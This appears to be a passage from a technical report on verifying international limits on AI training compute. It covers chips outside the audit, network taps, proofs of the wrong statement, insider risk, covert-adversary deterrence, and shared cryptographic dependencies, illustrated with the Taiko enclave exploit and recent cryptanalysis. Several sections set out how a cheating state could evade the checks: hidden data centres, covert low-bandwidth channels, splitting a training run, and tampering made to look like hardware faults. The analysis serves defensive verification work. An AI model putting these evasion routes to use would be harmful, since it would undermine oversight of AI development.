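Even if the log, the beacon and the proof all work, the verifier can still accept a false claim. The prover might have trained on chips that nobody monitored, or the proof might establish something other than what the treaty requires. These risks belong to no single tool, so an analyst who checks the stack one tool at a time can easily miss them. The formula for the stack needs four more terms:

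F = card + proof + audit + U + B + M + P

- U: the prover trains on chips, or at times, that nobody monitors.
- B: traffic bypasses the sensors.
- M: the proved statement doesn't match the treaty rule.
- P: people or procedures fail, for example during installation.

Each of the four is a single point of failure.

### Chips outside the audit

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but only 15 percent of the total to specific facilities, partly because it looked only for large ones. Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

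For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that is far too coarse. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for training, a hidden site would reach the limit quickly:

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 9.5 months |

A state could also combine several small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that training spread over many data centres will lose little efficiency, so small sites matter too. A site could also be under the sea, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily such sites could be detected.

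Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. At declared sites, they could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. For chips sold before the agreement, the verifier has to rely on declarations, sales records and informants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests interviewing people who build and run data centres, including cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

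The prover can also run undeclared work on chips that the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check it, and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose a site runs 16,384 H100s for 90 days, or about 35 million chip-hours. At the rate above, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 2 percent of the total. The verifier would therefore have to account for more than 98 percent of the chips' time, including repairs and idle periods. The prover could help by switching idle chips off and letting the verifier confirm that they stay off.

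### What the sensors miss

Cankaya assumes that a monitored group of servers can communicate with the outside only through a tapped link. A single unrecorded cable would make this false, and so could a signal sent by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such hidden channels below a kilobit per second than to eliminate them.

At one kilobit per second, copying out the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words of text per second, enough for someone to use a model secretly. A leak of this size would hardly affect a limit on training but could defeat a ban on certain uses.

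Another limitation of the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is that its tap or network card monitors traffic between servers, but not the data that chips inside a server exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips. If a run splits single layers across these chips, the verifier has no independent record of what they exchange and must rely on the prover's own Merkle roots.

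A single server with eight H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The greater risk is that many servers could each train an undeclared model internally and share their progress only occasionally. The sensors would detect those exchanges, but the verifier would have to notice a small amount of unexplained traffic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the network observation "disproportionately load-bearing" for their trust model. It is the only evidence about the run that the prover doesn't produce itself. It is also how the verifier detects extra training steps. Yet it depends on three unsolved problems:

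- **Speed.** A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second, while NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card can hash only about 10. The authors want an open, formally verified tap that can keep up.
- **Matching.** The verifier must match the hashed traffic to the numbers in the proof. The layout of the messages depends on settings in NVIDIA's communication software, and some messages contain partial sums instead of the finished numbers that the prover commits to.
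- **Traffic inside servers.** NVIDIA's current security features can't hash NVLink traffic at the necessary speed.

The running example uses an attested card, which the paper recommends only for early adopters. The paper argues that an agreement meant to withstand well-resourced adversaries needs taps that belong to the verifier.

### A proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the treaty forbids any model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to produce. The proof in the running example covers only the operations in the declared steps, because its running total adds those up and doesn't measure what the chips do.

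Take a model with 30 billion weights that processes 4 million tokens (pieces of text) per step for 1.25 million steps. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token:

f = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^17

F = 1.25 million × f = 9 × 10^23

The total is below the limit, so the proof passes. But the prover may have done other work to produce the model. With invented but plausible figures, the full account might be:

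| Work | FLOP | Does the proof count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Earlier training that produced the "initial" weights | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| Reinforcement learning after the main run | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| Writing training text with another model | 2 × 10^23 | No |
| Abandoned trial runs | 1 × 10^23 | No |
| Total | 2 × 10^24 | |

The model took twice the permitted computation, yet every number in the proof is correct. The checks for wider models, extra data and extra steps don't catch the excess, because the prover described the declared run accurately.

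The initial weights are the most serious gap. The prover commits to them before training but doesn't prove that they are random. It could therefore split one large run into two declared runs, each below the limit, and start the second with the final weights of the first. Changing a single weight would hide the link, because the Merkle roots would no longer match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of where the initial weights came from as a possible upgrade, but it is not ready to deploy.

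The states could instead narrow the treaty to cover only the main training run. The proof would then match the rule more closely, but the other work would be unregulated. The states would also need to define what counts as an operation, since a chip can do more multiplications per second at lower numerical precision.

Even a perfectly matched rule may not achieve what the states want. Scher and Thiergart use a training limit as an example partly because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk. Cankaya expects a check on total FLOP would not be enough to stop covert development or use, because it shows little about which models a state runs or for what purpose. Faster algorithmic progress would weaken the limit further, because the same amount of computation would produce a more capable model.

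### People, installation and updates

Cankaya divides the physical assumptions according to how closely someone must watch each item:

| Treatment | Items |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People entering and leaving, and the devices they touch; suspicious radio or sound from the servers; the cabling of taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
| Inspected by random sample | Analog parts that control where data can flow; the sensors that watch for hidden signals; who made each device; any tamper-evident seals |
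| Never trusted, even after inspection | Information-processing chips that the relying party did not make at home; software that it did not write at home and that nobody can formally verify |

Random inspections, like random audits, can easily miss a single change. A site with 16,384 chips in servers of eight has 2,048 servers, each with a network card. Inspectors who examine 100 random cards are 99 percent likely to find an altered one if the prover has altered 5 percent of them, but only 5 percent likely if it has altered just one. Since one hidden cable can be enough to bypass the sensors, the cabling needs continuous monitoring.

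The last row rules out the attested card in the running example unless the verifier's own country made it, in which case the prover can't trust it. Cankaya doesn't expect seals and similar protections alone to stop a highly capable adversary, so the site also needs guards, cameras and sensors.

Guards and inspectors can be compromised too. An inspector might carry secrets out for the verifier, or a guard might ignore an extra cable for the prover. Cankaya suggests that the prover could require inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Cankaya's design starts with a system that is already running correctly and leaves open how to install and power the taps securely.

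The verifier's own software falls under the same rule. The verifier should either write its proof checker at home or use one that experts have formally verified, and every update requires the same care. Cankaya mentions that a small, simple device could check that both sides have signed a program before anyone runs it. This stops either side from changing the program alone, but both could still approve a version with a bug. Refusing all updates would leave known bugs in place. Updates also let the verifier re-examine old records with better software, and a cheater can't know what future versions will detect.

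### When does a failed check show cheating?

A failed check deters cheating only if the verifier can show that the prover cheated. Cankaya points out that a mismatch can come from a deliberate change, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or a mistake in the checking software.

Hardware errors alone could cause many false alarms. Suppose a million-step run has 1,000 unreported errors, which is Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' upper estimate, and each is in a different step. If the verifier checks 1,000 whole steps and notices every error in them, it should find one corrupted step on average, even if the prover is honest.

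The states could agree to tolerate a few mismatches, but this would also help a cheater:

| Mismatches tolerated | Honest prover fails | Prover cheating in 0.1% of steps passes | Prover cheating in 1% of steps passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 14% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 2% | 86% | 0.5% |

Tolerating three mismatches protects honest provers and still catches large-scale cheating, but it lets most small-scale cheating through. A test that distinguished hardware faults from deliberate changes would help, and faults often have recognisable causes, such as overheating or a failing row of memory. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list such a test as an open problem and warn that a sophisticated cheater could make its changes look like natural errors.

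If repeating a computation gives a different result, the states must investigate, because the cause could be a fault, a false record or an undeclared workload. Cankaya wants the states to test the system in advance to learn what normally causes false alarms. They would also agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage and always ends by attributing the mismatch to either a technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details of the investigation open, but cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

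### The covert-adversary model

Cankaya assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. This idea comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). Cryptographers had usually considered either "semi-honest" parties, which follow the rules but try to learn secrets, or "malicious" ones, which may do anything. A covert adversary is in between, because it is willing to break the rules but doesn't want to be caught.

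The model measures protection with a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let a party cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least:

ε × p

For example, if ε is 0.5 and a party cheats in 1 percent of sessions, the others must catch it in at least 0.5 percent of sessions. The definition multiplies by p because there is no cheating to catch in the sessions where the party behaves honestly. An undetected cheat can still succeed completely.

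The model also requires a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning it almost never accuses an honest party. Aumann and Lindell note that a cheater could otherwise blame a fault in the protocol. An AI audit doesn't meet this requirement as long as hardware errors look like cheating.

Crashes raise a similar problem. Aumann and Lindell's basic definitions may treat a party that stops midway as a cheat, on the grounds that an honest party could save its work to disk and resume. Their stricter version never does, and *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes this guarantee as important in most settings. An audit that rejects a claim whenever data are missing is closer to the basic version.

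Other states may need evidence of cheating before they join in a penalty. The original model doesn't provide any, but *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) describes a later version that produces a proof third parties can check. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), this proof reveals none of the honest parties' private data.

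All versions of the model deter cheating only if getting caught harms the cheater. Aumann and Lindell think it does in many business, political and diplomatic settings, where cheaters fear embarrassment and a loss of reputation. They don't assume that a party would avoid getting caught no matter what it had to give up.

The cost must be higher if a cheater can keep what it gained. In Aumann and Lindell's strongest definition, a party that gets caught learns nothing from the attempt. An audit at the end of a training run is weaker, because a prover that fails it still has the trained model. The penalty formula from Karamuk and colleagues assumes that a prover gains nothing if it gets caught. If it keeps a model worth G, and the audit catches it with probability p, the penalty L must instead satisfy:

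p × L ≥ G

With a 63 percent chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 1.6 times the gain to deter cheating if a caught prover keeps the model, compared with 0.6 times if the prover loses it. The 1.6 rises to 3.2 if the states can attribute only half of the detected cases to cheating.

A state that expects a decisive military advantage from the model might accept any penalty the others could impose. A state that already plans to leave the agreement would also have little to lose. The audit could still reveal a violation by either state but would probably not prevent it.

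## Where do separate layers depend on the same thing?

Two assumptions can depend on the same key, company or mathematical problem. The formulas so far don't show this, because they give each assumption its own letter.

A shared dependency is most dangerous where the design relies on two parties not failing together, such as the log's operator and its witnesses. If one event can make both fail, they are a hidden single point of failure.

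### Drawing the dependencies

An analyst can look for these cases with a diagram:

1. List the exact product and version in each layer. "A log" is too vague, because two logs may use different signatures.
2. Under each product, write down the keys, algorithms, vendors, code libraries, build systems and administrators that it relies on. A build system is the set of computers that turns source code into a running program.
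3. Do the same for each of those items, and stop at things like a mathematical problem, a factory or a named official.
4. Give each item one name throughout the diagram.
5. Mark every item that more than one layer, or more than one backup, leads to.
6. Put the marked items into the fault formula and simplify it. Any letter that ends up alone is a single point of failure.

The third step matters because the shared item may be several levels down. Base, a network built on Ethereum, uses both enclave signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, and its documentation shows them as separate paths. But Base registers an enclave only after checking a proof of its attestation, and either RISC Zero or SP1 produces that proof. SP1 also produces the proofs on the zero-knowledge path. A soundness bug in SP1 could therefore let a false proof through on that path and let a fake enclave register on the other.

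The fourth step is harder than it looks because the same dependency can have several names. EVM Threat Models, a reference site about Ethereum, uses the names BN254, alt_bn128 and BN256 for the same elliptic curve. An analyst who copied these names from different manuals would draw three items instead of one and miss the shared dependency.

Shared code can turn one mistake into many failures. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) describes a bug in the signing code of SecondFi, a digital wallet. The code left out a secret value that the standard requires, so outsiders could work out signing keys from public transactions. Two attackers took about $2.4 million from 374 wallets in June 2026. Each wallet had its own key, but all the keys depended on the same code. If five log witnesses ran the same faulty signing program, outsiders could work out all five keys in the same way.

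A library bug can also undermine two layers that each work properly. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report a bug that their AI auditor found in a library for programs that run on OpenVM. The bug let a prover fake the result of a pairing check, the kind of equation that Groth16 uses, although OpenVM's own proof system was not at fault. drand's signatures also rely on pairings, so if the public audit program had used this library to check the beacon, it could have accepted a random value that the prover invented. OpenVM's developers have since fixed the library.

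### Shared parts in the running example

The running example leaves some product choices open. Widely used products rely on the following algorithms:

| Part of the stack | Typical product | Hash function | Public-key mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Intel SGX and TDX | SHA-256 | ECDSA signatures on the curve P-256 |
| Attestation | AMD SEV-SNP | SHA-384 | ECDSA signatures on P-384, under an RSA root key |
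| Log and witnesses | Sigsum | SHA-256 | Ed25519 signatures on Curve25519 |
| Beacon | drand's quicknet | SHA-256 | BLS signatures on BLS12-381 |
| Inner proof | RISC Zero | Poseidon2 and SHA-256 | None |
| Outer proof | Groth16 on Ethereum | Inherits the inner proof's | Pairings on BN254 |

SHA-256 appears in almost every row. If the prover could find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, it might be able to open one log entry as two different sets of data. The network observer's hashes would have the same weakness. The beacon would not be affected, because each round has only one valid signature and a collision elsewhere doesn't change it.

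The five different curves in the last column all rely on the difficulty of the same kind of problem, recovering a secret number from public points on the curve. A flaw in one curve would affect only the products that use it, but someone with a general method for solving the problem could forge the attestation, the log's signatures and the outer proof, and predict the beacon.

The witnesses would not help. The formula for the log was H + (O + K)·W, where H is a broken hash function, O a dishonest operator, K a stolen log key and W a lack of honest witnesses. Let Q mean that the prover has the general method. It could then calculate the log's signing key and every witness's key from the public keys, so Q belongs on both sides of the "and":

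log = H + (O + K + Q)·(W + Q) = H + Q + (O + K)·W

Q alone is now enough to cause failure, and a larger quorum does not reduce that risk. In the earlier five-witness example, requiring all five cosignatures instead of four cut the chance of failure from 0.9 to 0.001 percent. With a separate 2 percent chance of Q, the same change cuts it only from about 2.8 to 2.0 percent.

The verifier can still protect itself cheaply by saving every root when the log publishes it, because forged signatures can't change the saved copy.

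The diagram should also include companies and people. NVIDIA could supply the training chips, the network cards and the software that moves data between machines. The verifier uses the network cards to get evidence that doesn't come from the prover's chips, but someone who controlled NVIDIA's update system could alter both the cards and the chips.

Administrators are easy to overlook because they do nothing during a normal audit, but they maintain the list of approved card programs, the list of witnesses and the hash of the public audit program. If one office can change all three, one corrupt official there could defeat the card, the log and the proof without tampering with any of them.

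### The Taiko failure

In June 2026, Taiko's verification system, which was designed to combine enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs, accepted a forged result. Taiko is a rollup, a network that processes transactions itself and reports the outcome to Ethereum. Ethereum programs called contracts check evidence for each report, and a bridge releases money based on the reports that pass.

Taiko's developers planned for the failure of a single proof system. Taiko's *Update on Multi-Proofs* describes an approach that uses both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. The network started in 2024 with Intel's SGX and later added other systems.

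According to BlockSec, the attacker needed two separate mistakes:

- **An exposed key.** Someone had left a private signing key in a public code repository. The key identifies Taiko as the publisher of its enclave programs.
- **An incomplete policy.** The contract that checked attestations did not reject enclaves running in debug mode, a setting for developers that lets a machine's owner read and change an enclave's memory.

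Debug mode doesn't change a program's measurement, so the attacker could run the approved program, with Taiko's identity attached, without any protection. Intel's hardware produced a genuine attestation that correctly recorded the debug setting, but the contract ignored that setting and registered the enclave as a trusted prover. The attacker could then take the enclave's signing key from its exposed memory and sign false results, and the bridge paid out about $1.7 million.

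The main failure in this attack was a policy that accepts something it should reject (P in the earlier formula for the card). Unlike the memory attacks of 2025, the attack didn't require physical access, and nobody stole a key from Intel.

Early on, Taiko and the security firm Blockaid both blamed a different cause, the way the bridge checked messages, according to The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* (2026). BlockSec's later explanation is compatible with this, because once the contracts had accepted a false state of the network, a message that matched it would look valid.

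The accounts also disagree on the size of the loss and the date of the attack. Blockaid put the loss at around $1 million, while PeckShield and then Taiko itself put it at about $1.7 million. QuillAudits' *Taiko Bridge $1.7M Leaked SGX Enclave Key Exploit (Explained)* (2026) dates the attack to 21 June, and BlockSec dates it to 22 June. Time zones may explain the different dates, because L2BEAT records that Taiko's normal activity stopped at 02:10 UTC on 22 June, when it was still the evening of 21 June in New York. The network submitted no new transaction data for almost eight days.

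BlockSec doesn't discuss why the zero-knowledge proofs failed to stop the forgery. Most likely, the attacker left them out, which the rules allowed. By March 2026, L2BEAT described a rule that required proofs from two of four systems. One had to come from an SGX enclave running Geth, a program that implements Ethereum's rules. The other could come from SP1, RISC Zero or a second SGX enclave running Reth, another implementation. L2BEAT pointed out that two SGX proofs were therefore enough, without a zero-knowledge proof.

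The evidence that this rule still applied in June is indirect. OpenZeppelin, which audited a newer version of Taiko's code, lists several contracts for combining proofs, including one for any two systems and one for SGX plus a zero-knowledge proof. The list doesn't show which was active. In its entry for an upgrade on 3 August, L2BEAT says that every result "now requires" at least one proof from SP1 or RISC Zero, which implies that the earlier rule did not require one.

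If the rule was the one from March, a false result needed two forged proofs:

F = G·(R + S + Z)

Here G and R mean that the attacker can forge the Geth and Reth enclave proofs, and S and Z mean the same for SP1 and RISC Zero. The formula appears to have no single point of failure. Two implementations do protect against a bug in one of them. But both enclaves depended on SGX, and L2BEAT's records from September show two copies of the same attestation contract. If the same mistakes let an attacker forge both enclave proofs, R is the same event as G:

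F = G·(G + S + Z) = G

The zero-knowledge proofs disappear from the formula. They could have been perfect, and the attacker would still have succeeded.

Since August, Taiko has refused a pair of SGX proofs. Every accepted pair now contains either one enclave proof and one zero-knowledge proof, or two zero-knowledge proofs from different systems:

F = G·S + G·Z + S·Z

This formula covers only the proofs. Any four of the five members of Taiko's Security Council can change Taiko's contracts immediately, and no one can veto the change. Until September 2026, this required seven of nine members. The council can replace all the proof checkers at once, so every checker depends on the same small group.

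### Codebreaking as a common cause

A mathematical discovery that breaks an algorithm can defeat every layer that uses it. A better codebreaker, whether a person or an AI system, may break several unrelated algorithms within a few months, so even layers that use different algorithms can fail together. Signing everything with two algorithms helps only if the same attacker can't break both.

In July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for signatures that resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack 2^64 times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

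No layer of the running example uses HAWK, which nobody had deployed, so the attack matters mainly for how a verifier judges other assumptions. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, and the model found it in 60 hours for about $100,000. Years of unsuccessful human attacks are therefore weaker evidence than they were that an algorithm is safe.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers. These were on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than earlier security estimates would suggest. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*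 (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers found that the algorithm does not break the US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to these standards.

The current layers don't use lattice-based cryptography. If a verifier replaced all its elliptic-curve signatures with ML-DSA, which is lattice-based, the card, the log and the witnesses would have a new shared dependency. Signatures built only from hash functions would avoid it, though they are larger.

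A statement on 5 December was more worrying for algorithms already in use. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and reported no effect on the newer US post-quantum standards, but both brought forward their own move to them. They did not disclose the names of the algorithms or the methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

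The companies' statement doesn't name the affected algorithm, so a verifier can't find it on its diagram. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, so AMD's longer RSA root key is probably unaffected. However, AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves, and the statement doesn't rule those out. Until the companies publish more, it is safest to assume that any of the older public-key algorithms in the table could be affected.

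The order of disclosure also matters between rival states. The companies told the US government first, and the US briefed Britain. For a time, some governments knew which assumptions were in doubt while others still relied on them.

The next day, the Ethereum Foundation warned that a specific curve, BN254, "should now be treated as insecure" against ordinary computers (White, *Assume it's cooked*). The Foundation did not explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack. Justin Drake, one of its researchers, thought that well-resourced attackers could probably exploit it. Neither announcement gives enough detail to tell whether both concern the same discovery. The Foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

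Zellic's *BN254 security level* puts BN254 at about 102 bits of security, below the 128 its designers intended, and notes that the digital currency Zcash switched to BLS12-381 for this reason.

The warning makes this more than a theoretical risk for the running example and is a reason to change its design. RISC Zero's standard outer proof uses Groth16 on BN254, so a prover that can break the curve could forge that proof. The card, the log and the inner proof would be unaffected. The prover's secrets would also stay safe, because Groth16 hides them even from someone who can break the curve.

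An ordinary software bug would do much less damage than a weakness in the curve, which would affect every correct program that uses it. For example, *CVE-2025-30147* (Sanso, 2025) describes how Besu, one of the programs that run Ethereum, mishandled a check on points of this curve. Replacing the faulty program solves that kind of problem.

The warning also affects Taiko's repair. Proofs from SP1 and RISC Zero normally reach Ethereum in wrappers that use BN254. Let E mean that someone can break the curve, and let s and z stand for all other failures of the two systems. Then S is E + s, Z is E + z, and the August formula becomes:

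F = E + G·s + G·z + s·z

E is a single point of failure because an attacker could use it to forge both zero-knowledge proofs and skip the enclave. Under the March rule, E alone was not enough, since one proof always had to come from an enclave. The upgrade removed the shared dependency on the enclave but exposed the one on E. L2BEAT lists only two approved provers, so an outsider would also have to compromise one of them.

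BLS12-381 may not be a safe replacement. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considers the cryptography of Ethereum's validators comfortably safe. Validators, the computers that approve new blocks, sign with BLS12-381, the same curve drand uses. If an attack on BN254 also worked on BLS12-381, the prover could predict the audit and forge the outer proof.

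A large quantum computer would do even more damage. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 256-bit curve within minutes. They assume that about one in a thousand operations has an error. No machine was close to that size when the paper appeared in March. Breaking a larger curve such as P-384 would take only a modestly bigger computer, so larger curves offer little lasting protection.

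A large enough quantum computer could calculate a chip maker's elliptic-curve signing key from its public certificate and create attestations for cards that don't exist. The prover's secrets would also be at risk if elliptic curves protected the connection, because the verifier could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later.

| Development | Layers touched | Layers spared |
|---|---|---|
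| HAWK attack | None, but planners lose a possible replacement for current signatures | All current layers |
| New lattice algorithm | None now; lattice signatures might weaken later | All current layers |
| Weaknesses announced on 5 December | Unknown | Anything that relies only on the newer US post-quantum standards |
| BN254 warning | Outer proof | Card, log and inner proof; the beacon if its curve holds |
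| Large quantum computer | Card, log, beacon and outer proof | Inner proof and hash commitments |

Of the developments in the table whose targets are known, none breaks the inner proof. This strengthens the case for checking that proof directly instead of relying on the wrapper.

### The origin of the curve seeds

Research can also make an assumption more credible. The US National Security Agency (NSA) helped to create the family of curves that includes P-256 and P-384. The designers derived each curve from a "seed", a long number that should have been arbitrary. The NSA supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 but never explained where they came from. Critics suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

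This suspicion matters in a treaty because a rival of the United States would have good reason to distrust an attestation that depends on a curve from the NSA, as both Intel's and AMD's do.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports that one of the company's internal models traced the seeds in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. An agency searching for a special curve is very unlikely to have chosen its seeds this way, so a deliberate backdoor is now much less plausible.

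The finding supports the attestation layer and any log that signs with P-256. It does not affect Ed25519, BLS12-381 or BN254, whose designers chose their curves by other methods. P-256 is still as vulnerable to a quantum computer as before.

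## How is the full list of assumptions written down and scored?

The discovery about the NSA's seeds made one assumption more credible, and the warning about BN254 made another much less credible. A verifier can act on such news only if it knows which of its assumptions the news affects. An assumption ledger is a written list that records this for the whole stack.

### What each row contains

A ledger has one row for each assumption and nine columns:

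1. The assumption, in one sentence that somebody could test. "The card is secure" is too vague. "Nobody has extracted the signing key of a listed card" is better, because a single stolen key would refute it.
2. Its kind. Besides mathematical, physical and institutional assumptions, a stack has assumptions about software (the code does what its description says) and definitions (the proved statement means what the treaty means).
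3. Who relies on it: the verifier, the prover or both.
4. The property it supports: soundness, confidentiality or the acceptance of honest claims.
5. The evidence for it, and any evidence against it.
6. What happens if it fails.
7. Whether anyone would notice the failure.
8. What could replace it.
9. When someone will next review it.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) defines a trust assumption as a decision about how far to trust the parts of a system, together with an assessment of the risks if that decision is wrong. The sixth column covers the risk assessment, which is easy to leave out.

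An assumption that nobody has examined needs its own label in the evidence column. In Abak's format for records of AI decisions, a check that nobody could carry out never counts as a pass, and each record lists what it does not cover. A ledger should follow the same rule, because readers could otherwise take an empty cell to mean that no problem was found.

### How existing formats compare

Fault trees give the cut sets, and an overall failure probability if the analyst supplies the individual probabilities, but they have no place to record evidence, replacements or dates. The analyst also has to know what to include in the tree. For catastrophic risks from AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts often dispute both the scenarios and the numbers.

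*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a related method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. This method works in the opposite direction, forward from possible failures, and then ranks the risks. A ledger row looks much like an entry in such an analysis. But an analyst who considers failures one at a time can miss a pair that is dangerous only in combination, such as a dishonest log operator and dishonest witnesses.

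Assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets some requirement, are strongest on evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes an international standard under which a case should include its evidence and "explicit assumptions". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe a version in which any step can have a "sideclaim", a condition that must be true for the step to work. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. However, an assurance case supports one main claim, so the prover and the verifier would need separate cases.

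L2BEAT publishes something close to a scored list of trust assumptions for networks built on Ethereum. Its *Risk Rosette Framework* grades each network green, yellow or red on five risks. The rules are specific enough for anyone to check. For example, one grade depends on how long users have to withdraw their money before an unwanted upgrade takes effect. At least 30 days is green, at least 7 is yellow, and anything less is red.

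L2BEAT reviews each of the five risks as if the others were green, so the grades don't show what happens when two things fail together. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* explains a separate rating, which summarises how much control people have over a network but doesn't measure bugs. L2BEAT warns that a team could easily launch a very unsafe network with the highest rating. L2BEAT revises its rules often. For example, in February 2026, its *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* barred networks with a red trusted setup from the middle rating.

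Ishmaev and colleagues found in L2BEAT's data on 129 projects that about 86 percent allowed instant upgrades with no time for users to leave. They object that existing frameworks barely cover who makes the decisions and who suffers if an assumption fails. The third column of a ledger records who bears the risk.

The Ethereum Foundation has also proposed an "assurance card" to help institutions compare privacy systems. IPTF's *RFP*, a request for proposals on the Foundation's website, asks for a template that covers:

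- the parties and hardware that users must trust;
- the cryptographic assumptions;
- who can change the system;
- how it can fail and what information it can leak.

The request also calls for a guide to the risks that an institution can reduce by itself, and three to five attack scenarios for each type of system. The cards would describe general types, such as enclave-based systems, but a verifier needs a card for the exact product and version. Full audits of particular products are outside the project's scope. The request also leaves out how the assumptions combine.

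Research papers usually put their assumptions in a threat model, which describes what an attacker can and can't do. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) present a system that uses enclaves and public logs to record how developers made an AI model. They trust the log services and the verifiers, assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and exclude physical attacks. This makes the scope of their claims clear, but a treaty verifier has to worry about physical attacks, and the threat model doesn't estimate how likely they are. An assumption about known vulnerabilities also needs a review date, since a newly published attack can make it false at any time.

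Some threat models are more detailed. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses enclaves to issue digital credentials based on private documents, and it states its assumptions party by party. It requires a minimum platform version and explains that a credential from a compromised enclave stays valid, even if the compromise was brief.

Scher and Thiergart give a trust requirement, a feasibility rating and a development time for each mechanism they consider for verification agreements. One mechanism is a data centre that both sides trust, where they could repeat a small part of a training run. It requires confidence that the model's secrets are highly unlikely to leak, and its estimated development time is one to six years. Such estimates would be useful in the replacement column, because a replacement that takes six years to develop won't be ready for an audit next month.

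### A ledger for the running example

The ledger below covers the running example, with a rule that four of the log's five witnesses must sign. The first table lists the assumptions and their consequences.

| Row | Assumption | Kind | Who relies on it | Property | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The card's maker has built in no backdoor and certified no fake cards | Institutional | Both | Soundness and confidentiality | The prover can invent traffic, or the card can leak secrets |
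| 2 | Listed cards sign only hashes of real traffic | Physical | Verifier | Soundness | The prover can invent traffic |
| 3 | The verifier's policy accepts only listed cards running the agreed program | Institutional | Verifier | Soundness | An altered card can pass |
| 4 | No bug in the audit program, circuits or checker lets a false proof pass | Software | Verifier | Soundness | The prover can prove false arithmetic |
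| 5 | Forging the inner proof takes at least 2^100 attempts | Mathematical | Verifier | Soundness | Same as row 4 |
| 6 | Nobody can forge the outer proof | Mathematical and institutional | Verifier | Soundness | Same as row 4 |
| 7 | The log's key signs only one version of the record | Institutional | Verifier | Soundness | If row 8 fails too, the prover can choose between two records |
| 8 | At most two of the five witnesses are dishonest | Institutional | Verifier | Soundness | If row 7 fails too, the prover can choose between two records |
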